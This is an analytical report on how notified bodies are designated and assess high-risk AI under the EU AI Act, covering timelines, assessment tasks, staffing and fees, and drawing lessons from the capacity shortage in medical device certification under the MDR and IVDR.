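The Danish company would ask for AIP 0102, AIP 0104, AIB 0201, and AIH 0204 (image processing) for its planned business. These codes would cover a camera-based door sensor in a lift and the stadium system.

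The 14 product and biometric codes and eight technology codes form 112 possible pairings, though many, such as expert systems in cableways, will hardly ever occur.

The technology codes will become outdated sooner than the product codes. AIH 0301 covers systems based on general-purpose models, while AIH 0401 lists agentic AI but is reserved for technologies that no other code covers. Software that plans and carries out tasks with the help of a general-purpose model could plausibly belong under either, so a cautious applicant would request both. It is also unclear what evidence would prove competence in "other emerging AI technologies", a category defined by what it excludes. The Commission can add, remove or move codes, subject to a three-month period in which Parliament or Council may object, but notified bodies would still need time to find experts for a new code.

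### Designation and the objection period

The notifying authority now decides whether the company meets the conditions. The AI Act gives it no deadline, and designations under the medical device laws have often taken well over a year.

If the authority approves the company, it notifies the Commission and the other member states through the Commission's electronic tool, giving the company's activities, procedures, codes and proof of competence. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 30*, an annotated copy of the amended provision. Without a certificate, they have two months, and the authority must also send evidence of the company's competence and explain how it will monitor the company.

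An objection pauses the process for an unknown time. The Commission consults the member states concerned and the company "without delay" and then decides whether the authorisation is justified, but it has no deadline for deciding.

Skipping accreditation saves time only in a country whose notifying authority has the staff to audit the applicant itself. Accreditation could take many months, while applying without it lengthens the objection period by only about six and a half weeks. But without an accreditation certificate, the notifying authority has to establish that the company is competent, and it may have fewer AI specialists than the accreditation body.

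Once the notification is complete, the company appears in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies. NANDO is the authoritative source for the number of notified bodies under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's June count covers national authorities but not the bodies they have notified.

Any count of notified bodies in NANDO, the EU's database of them, should give the date of the search and include only entries under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Many well-known certifiers are listed there under other laws, and a company that has said it plans to assess AI may not have applied. An undated guide that names "designated" AI Act bodies is therefore weak evidence that they are designated under the Act, even if every company on its list is a notified body under some other law.

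### One application for several laws

The 2026 amendment contains several shortcuts for companies that also work under product laws.

The single application leads to a single assessment, and existing notified bodies can use the same procedure to add the AI Act to their designation. The authorities for the two laws must cooperate and avoid duplicate checks. Unless the member state decides otherwise, the product-law authority also acts as the AI Act authority for this purpose, which should help in countries that are late in appointing an AI Act authority.

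The combined procedure is available only if the product law provides for it, and the amendment does not add it even to the medical device laws, which it uses as examples. Where a product law has no such procedure, the company has to file separate applications, and any coordination between the two authorities is voluntary.

Two other simplifications apply regardless of the product law. A body designated under several Section A laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and the resulting designation is valid for all of those laws. The Danish company therefore doesn't need separate AI designations for lifts and toys. It may also submit documents and certificates from its existing designations to speed up the new one.

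That could spare the company from proving again that it is insured, independent and properly organised. Its lift documents contain little about machine learning, however, so the authority still has to examine that part from scratch. Under the amendment's recitals, the level of scrutiny is to stay the same. The shortcuts therefore save more time for applicants held up by paperwork than for those that lack experts.

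A laboratory that specialises in face recognition and certifies no products gains almost nothing, because it has no product-law authority, earlier designation or documents to reuse.

### Assessing products before designation

The company may be able to assess AI in lifts and toys before it is designated under the AI Act. Under the amended Article 43(3), a body notified under a Section A law can assess high-risk AI if the authority responsible under that law has already checked that the body meets the requirements in four paragraphs of Article 31. Two of these paragraphs cover independence, one covers professional competence, and one requires the body to have staff permanently available who know the relevant types of AI.

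The last condition is likely to exclude many bodies. An authority that approved a company to assess lifts ten years ago had no reason to ask whether it employed anyone who could test a neural network. The evidence has to come from the assessment behind the existing notification, so hiring an expert now is not enough. On a strict reading, the company would first have to ask its product-law authority to assess its AI competence, which is much of the work that designation involves. A more generous authority might accept a past finding that the company had adequate technical staff for its products, but it would risk letting people assess models they don't understand.

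The original Act already contained this power but set no deadline for the bodies to seek an AI Act designation. The amendment requires them to apply by 28 January 2028. What happens after that date is unclear, because the operative text and the explanatory recital imply different outcomes.

Recital 18 describes a power that lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until the end of January 2028. The duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. If the recital were decisive, the power would expire six months before any manufacturer needed it, so it could be used only for assessments done early.

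Article 43(3) itself sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power. Recitals help to interpret EU law but cannot override its articles, so the article should prevail. That reading is also more sensible, since a transitional power is of little use if it ends before the duties start.

Still, the recital's reading has some support. The two dates match almost to the day, which suggests that the drafters intended an 18-month transition. The introduction to Annex XIV, which is part of the binding text, also restricts assessments to bodies designated under the AI Act. Article 43(3) is an exception to that rule, but a court could read it narrowly.

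The most plausible way to reconcile the texts is that a body that applies by 28 January 2028 keeps its power until the authority decides, while one that misses the date has to stop. It could still apply later, because the recital also allows applications after the 18 months. But neither text states this reading explicitly. A careful lift manufacturer will want to know whether its certificate would survive a challenge, and its notified body can reassure it most safely if the designation is already in place.

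A body that applies on the last day leaves its authority less than six months to process the application. For the objection period to end by the time the product duties begin, the authority must send the notification by 19 July 2028 if the body is accredited, or by 2 June if it is not. If many bodies wait until January 2028, the authorities will receive their applications all at once.

The interim power covers only Section A products, so a body needs a full AI Act designation before it can assess a biometric system such as face recognition. The Commission will send some of these assessments to notified bodies, because it is responsible for certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this group excludes AI related to Annex I products. The remaining systems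 are essentially biometric, so the Commission will need the same few specialists as everyone else.

### The critical path

Several steps can run side by side, so adding up all their durations would overstate the total. The company can recruit staff while the accreditation body sets up its programme, and both can proceed while parliament is still debating which authority to appoint. But the company can't apply for designation until the authority exists, and it needs its accreditation certificate for the short objection period. For an accredited applicant, the time to the first certificate is therefore:

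*the longer of (appointment of the authority) and (accreditation) + designation decision + objection period + first assessment*

Accreditation, in turn, takes as long as the slower of the accreditation body's and the applicant's preparations, plus the audit.

| Step | Known duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The member state appoints an authority | 12 to 17 months in Denmark, Italy and Finland; unfinished in 18 states after 22 months | Future of Life Institute |
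| The accreditation body sets up a programme and finds assessors | No time limit | EU accreditation law |
| The accreditation body audits the applicant | No time limit | EU accreditation law |
| The notifying authority decides on designation | No time limit | AI Act, Articles 28 to 30 |
| The Commission and other states may object | Two weeks with accreditation, two months without | Future of Life Institute |
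| The notified body completes its first assessment | Varies with the system and the provider's preparation | No fixed period in the AI Act |

In Denmark the appointment is done, so accreditation and designation determine the pace. In Austria the appointment may still do so.

If the first assessment of a face recognition system takes six months, a figure assumed here for illustration, the objection period has to end by 2 June 2027 for the assessment to be finished by 2 December 2027. An accredited company must then be notified by 19 May. Counting from early December 2026, this leaves five and a half months for the accreditation programme, the audit and the designation decision together. A company without accreditation would have to be notified by 2 April, less than four months from early December.

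The standards tighten the timetable further. The Commission might cite the cybersecurity standard in mid-April 2027. If an accreditation body waited until then, about five weeks would be left for its audit and the authority's decision, or about four months even if the first assessment took only three months.

If accreditation bodies want any biometric assessor to issue certificates by December 2027, they will have to start auditing applicants against draft standards. Governments and notifying authorities can't make up for a late start at the end of the process, because the objection period is already only two weeks.

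## What one assessment involves and how much expert time it takes

Whether a face recognition vendor can get a certificate by December 2027 depends partly on how long the notified body takes to examine its system. The AI Act sets no duration, number of hours or fee for the examination, but it prescribes the tasks. *Annex VII* of the Act lists them in order: an audit of the provider's quality management system, an examination of each AI system's technical documentation, a decision, and surveillance afterwards. Providers of biometric systems follow the whole procedure when they use a notified body. Makers of regulated products follow most of it alongside the law that covers their products.

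### Auditing the organisation

The stadium vendor applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another. This requirement stops companies from waiting in several queues at once, so a count of pending applications should not include the same case twice.

The application lists every AI system covered by the quality management system and includes the documentation for each. Auditors check the quality management system against the 13 aspects in Article 17 of the Act, including design control, data management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. They usually work by sampling. For example, an auditor might pick one release and ask who approved the training images, which tests the release failed and who decided to ship it despite those failures.

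The audit of the quality management system has the firmest criteria, because the finished standard EN 18286 covers it. The work also depends on the provider's size. The 2026 amendment scales the system to the size of the organisation and lets small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises meet some elements in a simplified way. A vendor with 12 employees should therefore have fewer procedures to audit than a multinational, though the required level of protection is the same.

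One organisational audit can cover several products. A vendor with five face recognition products under the same management system needs one organisational audit and five technical examinations, so assessing the first product takes the most expert time.

### Examining the system

For each product, the vendor files a second application with the technical documentation, which includes the design choices, the origin of the training data, the test results and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the biometric duties begin, so vendors that apply before it is published will have to write their plans without it.

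The specialists compare the file with the Act's requirements for the system itself. When they need the training, validation and test data, they get full access to it, remotely if necessary. They can then find problems that don't show up in a written summary. For example, the reported accuracy is probably too high if the same people appear in the training and test images. Similarly, test images that nearly all show adults in daylight are of little use for judging how well the system will work at a stadium gate on a winter evening.

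Two rules in the amendment could shorten this step. Companies up to the size of a "small mid-cap", the category just above small and medium-sized enterprises, may use a simplified documentation form, which the notified body must accept. A system that is shown to meet the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting those of the AI Act. The simplified form may save less time than expected, because the assessor still has to ask about anything a short answer leaves out.

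Systems built on another company's model can take longer to assess. The provider and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The assessor normally has no contract with the supplier, so if the agreement covers too little, the provider may be unable to answer the assessor's questions.

### Testing when the evidence is weak

If the notified body has doubts after reviewing the file, it can require the vendor to provide more evidence or run further tests. If it is not satisfied with the vendor's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can request the trained model and its parameters only when every other reasonable means has proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. This restriction protects trade secrets but can slow the assessment, because an assessor who suspects a flaw inside the model has to try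 the other methods first.

The body's own tests can require a lot of data. Suppose the vendor reports at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different people. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 30,000 independent comparisons without a single false match. This is because, if the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no false match in *n* comparisons is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Checking the rate separately for six demographic groups takes 180,000 comparisons. Photographs of 250 people yield about 31,000 pairs, but 250 people per group are too few because many pairs share a face and so are not independent.

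A computer can run these comparisons quickly. Obtaining lawful and representative face images takes much longer, and so does finding out why the system performs worse for one group.

Experts can work on another case while the vendor repeats a test, so 300 hours of work might be spread over six months or a year. Good preparation by the vendor shortens the wait and usually reduces the hours too. Tim McGarr of the certification company BSI said at an event covered in ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act’s conformity assessments* (2025) that medical device makers have known this level of scrutiny for years, while people from purely technological backgrounds are not used to it. This is a concern for biometrics, where many vendors are software companies and the duties begin first.

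### Certificates, changes and repeat visits

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, with conditions where necessary. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product, and requires a re-assessment for every extension. If the system fails, the body must give detailed reasons. A failure on the training data creates an especially large amount of work, because the vendor has to retrain the system before applying again and the body then has to examine what is largely a new model.

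While the certificate is valid, the vendor must report any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A vendor that improves its matching algorithm every quarter could report four changes a year, and a qualified person has to read each report. The vendor also reports intended changes to its quality management system and to the list of products under it.

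Annex VII requires periodic audits as well. The auditors get access to the premises where the vendor designs, develops and tests its systems, and they may test certified systems again. The annex doesn't set an interval, but medical device law and the standard for certifying management systems both require surveillance audits at least once a year, so notified bodies will probably audit AI vendors that often too.

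This recurring work leaves less and less time for new clients. In the earlier example, a body's two experts have 3,000 working hours a year between them, and a first assessment takes 300. Each certified client then takes 70 hours a year for an audit and changes, except in the fifth year, when a renewal takes 150 hours instead. All these figures are illustrative.

| Year | Existing clients | Hours for existing clients | Hours left | New clients assessed |
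|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 700 | 2,300 | 7 |
| 3 | 17 | 1,190 | 1,810 | 6 |
| 4 | 23 | 1,610 | 1,390 | 4 |
| 5 | 27 | 2,690 | 310 | 1 |

By the fifth year the body is as busy as ever but can take only one new client. To keep adding ten a year, it would have to keep hiring. Its first-year output would be a poor basis for a forecast because it has no existing clients that year.

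### The added audit for AI in regulated products

Jacobs and colleagues found no quality-system audit in product procedures such as Modules B, C, F and G. Under Module B, a notified body examines a design and usually a specimen, and under Module C, the manufacturer ensures that its production matches the approved type. Under Modules F and G, the body checks finished products. Module H1 is the most similar to Annex VII because it combines an audit of the quality system with an examination of the design. Among the Section A laws, only those on lifts and cableways offer it.

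Jacobs and colleagues argue that inspecting the product is inconclusive for much AI. Inspection works well for a pressure valve because one valve shows how others of the same design will behave. But an AI system that continues to learn can deteriorate after the inspection, for instance by becoming more biased when its own outputs shape the data it learns from. A black-box model can also behave unexpectedly in situations the inspector didn't try. Safety then depends on whether the company notices and corrects problems, and the procedures for doing so are part of its quality management system.

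The argument about learning is weaker for a lift's door sensor if the manufacturer freezes the model before sale, but the argument about unpredictable behaviour still applies.

The amended Article 43(3) adds the missing audit and periodic surveillance, but only where the AI in a product counts as high-risk. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the system, as under Annex VII. Certificates and changes to the AI system are still governed by the product law and the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications, not by Annex VII.

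The amount of extra work depends on whether the manufacturer is already audited. A maker of stroke software already undergoes quality-system audits under medical device law, so its auditors can add questions about AI to visits they would make anyway. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, asked in a position paper on the draft Act for a single set of technical documentation covering both laws, which would also spare reviewers from comparing two files. By contrast, a toy maker that has so far only sent in a specimen could face its first organisational audit, followed by repeat visits, and its notified body may have to hire auditors to carry them out.

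### The people

Assessing the stadium system takes at least six kinds of knowledge:

| Competence | A question the assessor has to answer |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Did images from the training set leak into the test set? |
| Statistics | Do the comparisons support the reported error rate for every group? |
| Biometrics | Do the tests reflect real cameras, crowds and lighting? |
| Security | Can a printed photograph fool the system? |
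| Auditing | Does the vendor follow its own procedures when a release is late? |
| Fundamental rights | What happens to a visitor whom the system wrongly flags? |

One person may cover two or three of these fields. The number of cases a team can complete is limited by the specialist whose hours run out first. If each case needs 150 hours from a biometrics expert and 20 from a fundamental rights specialist, a body with one of each, both working 1,500 hours a year, can complete ten cases a year. Adding a second rights specialist would not raise that number. The certification decision also requires a competent person who took no part in the assessment, which is a burden for very small bodies.

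The AI Act requires experienced staff but sets no minimum number of years. One benchmark is the European Commission's guidance on notified bodies for medical devices, which refers to at least two years of professional experience in the design, manufacture, testing or use of the technology and concludes that the bodies should usually hire people who have worked in those areas. By that standard, a graduate who joins a biometrics company in December 2026 would qualify in December 2028, a year after the biometric duties begin. The first assessors will therefore have to come from people already in the field. Training can teach them auditing and the law but can't replace the years of technical practice. They will probably also need to accompany experienced auditors before they lead an assessment.

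Hiring from industry can create a conflict of interest when a new assessor is assigned a former employer's product. The Commission's guidance addresses how long recruits should wait before working with former employers. In a specialised field like face recognition, this waiting period could keep new assessors from the products they know best.

Team-NB's paper also identified attracting AI experts as a major difficulty. Notified bodies compete with AI companies for these experts and have to pay them out of fees. At an assumed rate of €150 an hour, an expert with 1,500 billable hours a year brings in €225,000. That has to cover salary, insurance, accreditation and overheads, as well as any months in which a new recruit has no cases. A higher rate would allow better pay but cost providers more.

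### Fees and person-days

The official cost estimate looks too low for a notified body's work. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission put verification at €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000. At €150 an hour, this would pay for 20 to 50 hours, and it would be hard to complete an organisational audit, a data review and independent tests in that time. The estimate is a poor guide to the price of an Annex VII assessment, however, because it predates the final text and is an average for a category in which most systems use internal control.

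Sellers' prices usually cover work other than the conformity assessment itself. A consultancy's "AI Act certification package" can cover only preparation, because the certificate has to come from a notified body. A quote for ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers only the provider's management system. Neither price can be converted into person-days for an Annex VII assessment. Timed trial assessments would provide better evidence if notified bodies published separate hours for the audit, the review of technical documentation and the tests.

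Even then, two bodies might report very different totals for similar systems, because they lack a common method. A European framework standard for assessing AI was still in development when AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, revised its conformity assessment guide in December 2025.

Article 62 of the Act requires conformity assessment fees to take small providers' needs into account, with reductions in proportion to their size and market. But a start-up's face recognition system may need as much testing as a large company's. If so, the notified body earns less per hour from the start-up and has a reason to serve it last when it has more requests than it can handle.

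### AI tools for assessors

Some notified bodies already use AI on the documents they receive, mainly for simple checks. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports on a May 2026 panel in Lisbon held by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), whose members work largely on medical products. Sebastian Fischer of the German notified body TÜV SÜD described an in-house system trained on data that manufacturers volunteered. The system checks whether a file is complete, compares blocks of text for consistency, recognises references to standards and helps reviewers search. GMED, another notified body, built its digital application platform first and is still deciding where to add AI. It is considering ways to review manufacturers' data while keeping them in the manufacturers' own systems, which would also suit biometric data.

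The panel gave no measurements of time saved. The subject was on the programme again at a RAPS conference in Barcelona in November 2026, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*.

AI adoption across the wider industry looks low. In a survey described in the American National Standards Institute's (ANSI) *AI Adoption in Conformity Assessment*, 21% of assessment bodies used AI and another 15% were developing it. ANSI reports that 16% of users applied AI directly to assessment work, but also that 54% used it only for supporting tasks such as scheduling, training and marketing, which would leave up to 46% using it in assessments. Depending on which figure is right, between 3 and 10% of all bodies surveyed used AI in their core work. The survey was voluntary, according to its invitation, BMTA's *AIQI Consortium AI survey*, so bodies interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

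According to ANSI, one reason for the caution is uncertainty about what accreditation bodies will accept. The British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, have since tried to reduce that uncertainty. Their paper, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), explains how existing requirements apply to AI tools used in conformity assessment, without adding new ones.

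The technology is probably not the main obstacle. Erik Vollebregt, the lawyer who moderated the Lisbon panel, said that models can now read, cross-reference and summarise technical documents well enough to help qualified reviewers. But the rules for notified bodies are based on people's qualifications, so qualified staff have to approve all findings and decisions. Fischer added that these staff must base decisions on the documentation, not on an AI model's summary. Reviewers therefore still have to read the decisive passages. Vollebregt imagines that the AI systems of manufacturers and notified bodies will eventually settle simple matters between themselves and pass the rest to people.

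The time a tool could save depends on how much of an assessment is reading. Suppose reading and cross-checking take 120 of the 300 hours, and a tool halves that. The assessment then takes 240 hours, and a body with 3,000 hours a year can complete 12 or 13 assessments instead of ten. The Lisbon panel's examples did not include coding agents, which could also write and run many of the scripts for the body's own tests. In biometrics, that might save more time than speeding up document checks.

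Providers also use AI, and this can cancel the gain. Faster submissions don't raise the number of assessments a notified body can complete, so they lengthen the queue if the body is already full. Longer submissions are worse because they take more time to read. In the same example, files twice as long would eliminate the saving. Assessors can create extra work too. Vollebregt has noticed that auditors who appear to use AI ask questions that are "more polished" and "more prolific", and somebody at the notified body has to read every answer. AI will raise output most where providers use it to find gaps and contradictions before they submit, because that saves rounds of questions as well as reading time.

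## How medical device certification ran short of capacity

Medical devices are the best-documented case of an EU certification system that ran short of assessors. Two regulations adopted in 2017, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), required manufacturers to replace their old certificates. The notified bodies that issue the new certificates first had to obtain a new designation. The EU has since postponed the deadlines four times. Under current law, medical device notified bodies will also assess the AI in medical devices and in vitro diagnostics from August 2028.

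### Fewer bodies, more work

In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse was filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although a German notified body had certified its quality system. The scandal drew attention to how unevenly member states supervised their notified bodies. From 2013, teams from the European Commission and several member states inspected these bodies jointly. Some lost their designation or had to narrow it, and others left the field. The number of notified bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60.

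The inspections removed weak certifiers, as intended. But the clients of those certifiers moved to the remaining ones shortly before the 2017 regulations increased the workload of every certifier.

The regulations increased the work per device by requiring more clinical evidence and closer examination of the technical documentation. They also sent more products to outside assessment. Under the old directives, manufacturers could certify much medical software themselves. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that the MDR's Rule 11 ended this for most medical software, including most apps that patients use to manage their own condition.

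Bodies that already certified medical devices had to apply again for designation under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and a joint team of national, foreign and Commission experts examined each applicant. Applications opened in November 2017, and the first designation followed in January 2019. By the end of 2019, five months before the regulation was due to apply, about nine bodies could issue MDR certificates. Brexit then removed the British bodies, including the first one designated.

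### Applications and certificates under the MDR

In the table below, the counts of bodies for 2020 to 2025 come from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The 2026 count and all the figures for applications and certificates, which are running totals, come from surveys that the Commission ran itself until October 2022 and has paid for since. The latest of these, the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), covers every body designated under either regulation.

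| Year | Bodies designated under the MDR | Survey date | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 9 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 18 | February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| 2021 | 25 | September 2021 | 3,920 | 502 |
| 2022 | 36 | October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 42 | October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| 2024 | 50 | October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| 2025 | 52 | October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 |
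| 2026 | 52 | February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

Applications appear to fall in the last row only because a few bodies changed how they count them.

In the six months before October 2022, the bodies had issued 921 certificates, or about 150 a month. At that pace the total would have reached some 4,900 by May 2024, when certificates under the old directives were due to lapse. About 21,376 product certificates were valid under those directives, according to Emergo by UL's *New data available European Commission's data dashboard*. The bodies sped up and had issued 8,900 MDR certificates by June 2024. Old and new certificates don't correspond one to one, but the gap was far too wide to be explained by that. Without another postponement, manufacturers would have lost the right to sell thousands of products.

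By February 2026, manufacturers had filed about 22,200 applications for new certificates, excluding those refused, and about 9,700 first-time certificates had been issued, a difference of roughly 12,500. This difference overstates the backlog to the extent that manufacturers have withdrawn applications, which the survey does not count separately. Subtracting all certificates from all applications gives about 14,900, but this is a less accurate measure because the applications include 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, as well as refused and withdrawn cases, and the certificates include reissued ones. The total number of first-time certificates grew by about 2,600 in 2024 and 2,500 in 2025. At that rate, issuing even 6,250 more, half the estimated backlog, would take until the summer of 2028.

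Neither survey publishes a median time to certificate. They ask each body for its typical time and report the answers in bands. In February 2026, among bodies that had issued a certificate covering both a quality system and a product:

- 8% took 6 to 12 months;
- 51% took 13 to 18 months;
- 31% took 19 to 24 months;
- 10% took more than two years.

The median notified body took 13 to 18 months to issue a certificate, counted from the signed contract. Getting from application to signed contract took less than two months in 65% of cases and more than six months in about 5%. There is little sign of improvement. In the Commission survey summarised in Instituto Pedro Nunes' *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, 60% of bodies had taken 13 to 18 months and 29% had taken 19 to 24.

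Certification work is spread unevenly among the notified bodies. Of Team-NB's 41 members, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, and another six had issued between 300 and 1,000. The median was 68. Median staffing in conformity assessment was 22 full-time equivalents, against a mean of 91. Europe would lose more capacity if one of the largest bodies stopped taking clients than if several of the small ones closed.

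Team-NB's staff figures also allow a rough check on throughput. At the end of 2025, its members had 3,358 full-time-equivalent staff and 741 full-time-equivalent contractors working on conformity assessment. During the year they issued about 4,300 MDR certificates and at least 500 for diagnostics, or roughly 1.2 per full-time equivalent. The same people also carried out surveillance, handled changes and maintained about 21,000 certificates under ISO 13485, the quality standard for device makers. The ratio therefore shows how much of a mature certifier's time goes to work other than new certificates, but not how many hours one assessment takes.

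It is unclear whether notified bodies issued more or fewer certificates in 2025 than in 2024. According to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, the total number of certificates grew by 45% in 2025, after doubling in 2024. This is a running total, so its growth rate can fall even when the number of new certificates each year is steady. Team-NB's totals for the MDR alone imply a fall, from 4,810 new certificates in 2024 to 4,270 in 2025. The Commission-funded surveys imply a rise, from 4,898 in the year to October 2024 to 7,010 in the year to October 2025, but one notified body later revised its count downwards, so part of the rise may be an error.

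### In vitro diagnostics

The change was more abrupt for in vitro diagnostics. Under the old directive, notified bodies checked about 8% of these products, and manufacturers certified the rest themselves. In 2021 the Commission expected the share to rise to about 80% under the IVDR. Most makers of diagnostics therefore had neither a notified body nor a certificate to update, and many had never prepared a file for outside review.

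There were also fewer assessors at the start. Team-NB counts four bodies designated under the IVDR at the end of 2020, seven at the end of 2022 and 19 at the end of 2025. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 822 applications and the bodies had issued 268 certificates. By February 2026, the totals were 3,418 applications and 2,318 certificates.

Diagnostics now have 68 certificates per 100 applications, against 55 for other devices under the MDR, mostly because the latest extension lets makers of lower-risk diagnostics apply later. Class D, the highest-risk group, which includes tests for HIV in donated blood, accounts for 1,191 of the applications. The deadline for class C applications was in May 2026, after the survey, and the deadline for class B is in May 2027. Much of the demand that the IVDR created is therefore missing from the figures.

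EU reference laboratories also have to verify that class D tests perform as claimed, and their capacity is scarce too. Hiring more assessors at the notified bodies would therefore not be enough for these products. Between October 2024, when the laboratories became available, and February 2026, manufacturers applied for certificates for 357 class D devices in the laboratories' fields. The laboratories had scheduled or completed verification for 81.

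### Four postponements

| Adopted | Regulation | New date | Conditions for manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | (EU) 2020/561 | The MDR applies from 26 May 2021 instead of 26 May 2020 | None |
| January 2022 | (EU) 2022/112 | Existing diagnostics may stay on sale until May 2025, 2026 or 2027, depending on risk | No significant change to design or purpose |
| March 2023 | (EU) 2023/607 | Existing devices may stay on sale until 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on risk | Application by 26 May 2024, signed contract by 26 September 2024, and a quality management system that meets the MDR |
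| June 2024 | (EU) 2024/1860 | Existing diagnostics may stay on sale until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on risk | Quality management system by May 2025, application by May 2025, 2026 or 2027, and a signed contract four months later |

The 2020 postponement, a response to the pandemic, moved the MDR's start by a year but left the expiry of the old certificates in May 2024. The two systems therefore ran side by side for three years instead of four, and notified bodies could not easily visit factories during the first year.

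By 2022 the concern was the supply of devices. After a year of industry lobbying, EU ministers backed urgent measures to keep devices from being removed from the market, according to Citeline's *Council Of EU Supports Urgent MDR Action By European Commission*. A regulation in March 2023 then gave the riskiest devices, such as most implants, until the end of 2027 to be certified, and most others until the end of 2028.

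It also introduced a new kind of condition, under which a manufacturer kept the extra time only if it had applied to a notified body and signed a contract by fixed dates. The device also had to keep meeting the old directive, its design and purpose could not change significantly, and it could not pose an unacceptable risk. The 2024 regulation used the same approach for diagnostics. It also required manufacturers to give six months' notice before they stop supplying a device whose absence could seriously harm patients.

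Because of the ban on significant changes, a manufacturer waiting for its new certificate can sell the old version of its product but not a substantially improved one.

### Effects on supply

The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) states that shortages and withdrawals of critical devices appeared once the new rules applied. A study for the Commission by the consultancy EY, cited by RAPS, found that more than half of medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product range because of the two regulations. This share doesn't measure how serious the shortages and withdrawals are, because it counts a company that dropped one outdated catheter the same as one that stopped making heart valves for infants.

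In early 2025, manufacturers had signed fewer than 18,500 contracts under the MDR, compared with 21,376 product certificates under the old directives. Because more types of device now need a notified body, Emergo by UL took the lower number as a sign that manufacturers had discontinued some devices. But by October 2025, the number of contracts had passed 21,400. One contract can also cover several devices, and some contracts are for new ones, so the comparison can't show how many devices were discontinued.

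Withdrawn certificates are no better as a measure. Team-NB's members withdrew 1,090 in 2025, up from 714 the year before, but they had withdrawn 1,881 in 2016, before the regulations existed. The reasons for withdrawal include bankruptcies, failed audits and clients moving to another body.

The evidence that manufacturers moved launches abroad comes mainly from the industry. In a 2022 survey by its trade association, MedTech Europe, about half of the manufacturers that responded said they were giving, or planned to give, the EU lower priority for the first approval of new devices. Companies had an interest in emphasising the problem while lobbying for relief, and a stated plan is weaker evidence than a record of where products were launched. Still, a manufacturer that expects to wait a year and a half for a certificate has an obvious reason to start elsewhere.

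Small firms had particular difficulty finding a notified body in the early years. In the same MedTech Europe survey, about 15% of small and medium-sized manufacturers had no access to one designated under the MDR. Micro and small enterprises now make up about 65% of the medical device clients in Team-NB's size breakdown, so notified bodies do accept them. But that breakdown covers only firms that became clients, and the counts in the Commission-funded surveys begin only when a notified body receives a formal application. Both sources therefore miss start-ups that are told, before they can apply, that every notified body they contacted is full.

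### Rival explanations for the shortage

In its December 2025 reform proposal, the European Commission blames both notified bodies' limited capacity and manufacturers' lack of preparation. Based on the data, the relative importance of these causes seems to have changed over time.

Slow designation was probably the main constraint until 2021. There were 18 designated bodies at the end of 2020, and each certificate took well over a year of work, so few could have been issued by 2022 however good the applications were. The delay continues after designation because a new body has to find clients and complete its first cases. In February 2026, 13 of the 52 bodies designated under the MDR had yet to issue a certificate covering both a quality system and a product.

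The number of bodies explains less of the later increase in certificates. The bodies issued about 1,500 certificates in the 13 months to October 2022 and 7,010 in the year to October 2025, while their number grew by less than half between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Even if reissued certificates and counting errors account for much of the increase, most of the rest must have come from more staff per body, more experience, or work already under way in 2022.

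Manufacturers' files have been poor throughout. In October 2022, 10 of 32 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. In February 2026, 14 of 52 said so, a slightly smaller share. But the share of bodies that found fewer than a quarter of submissions complete fell from nearly half in 2022 to 29% in 2026. Citeline's *TEAM-NB Survey Shows Slow But Promising Progress Towards MDR/IVDR Certification* says that manufacturers are creating their own delays. The survey that Instituto Pedro Nunes summarises partly supports this. On average, a case spends 58% of its time with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. For diagnostics, the manufacturer's share is 61%.

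These figures come from the notified bodies, which have an interest in blaming their clients. The assessor may also cause a long wait on the manufacturer's side, for instance by requesting a test in month nine that it could have requested in month one. A file can be incomplete because the manufacturer was careless, or because nobody told it what that body expects. Member states seem to think unclear expectations are a real problem, since the Council reports broad support for making the bodies' practices more uniform.

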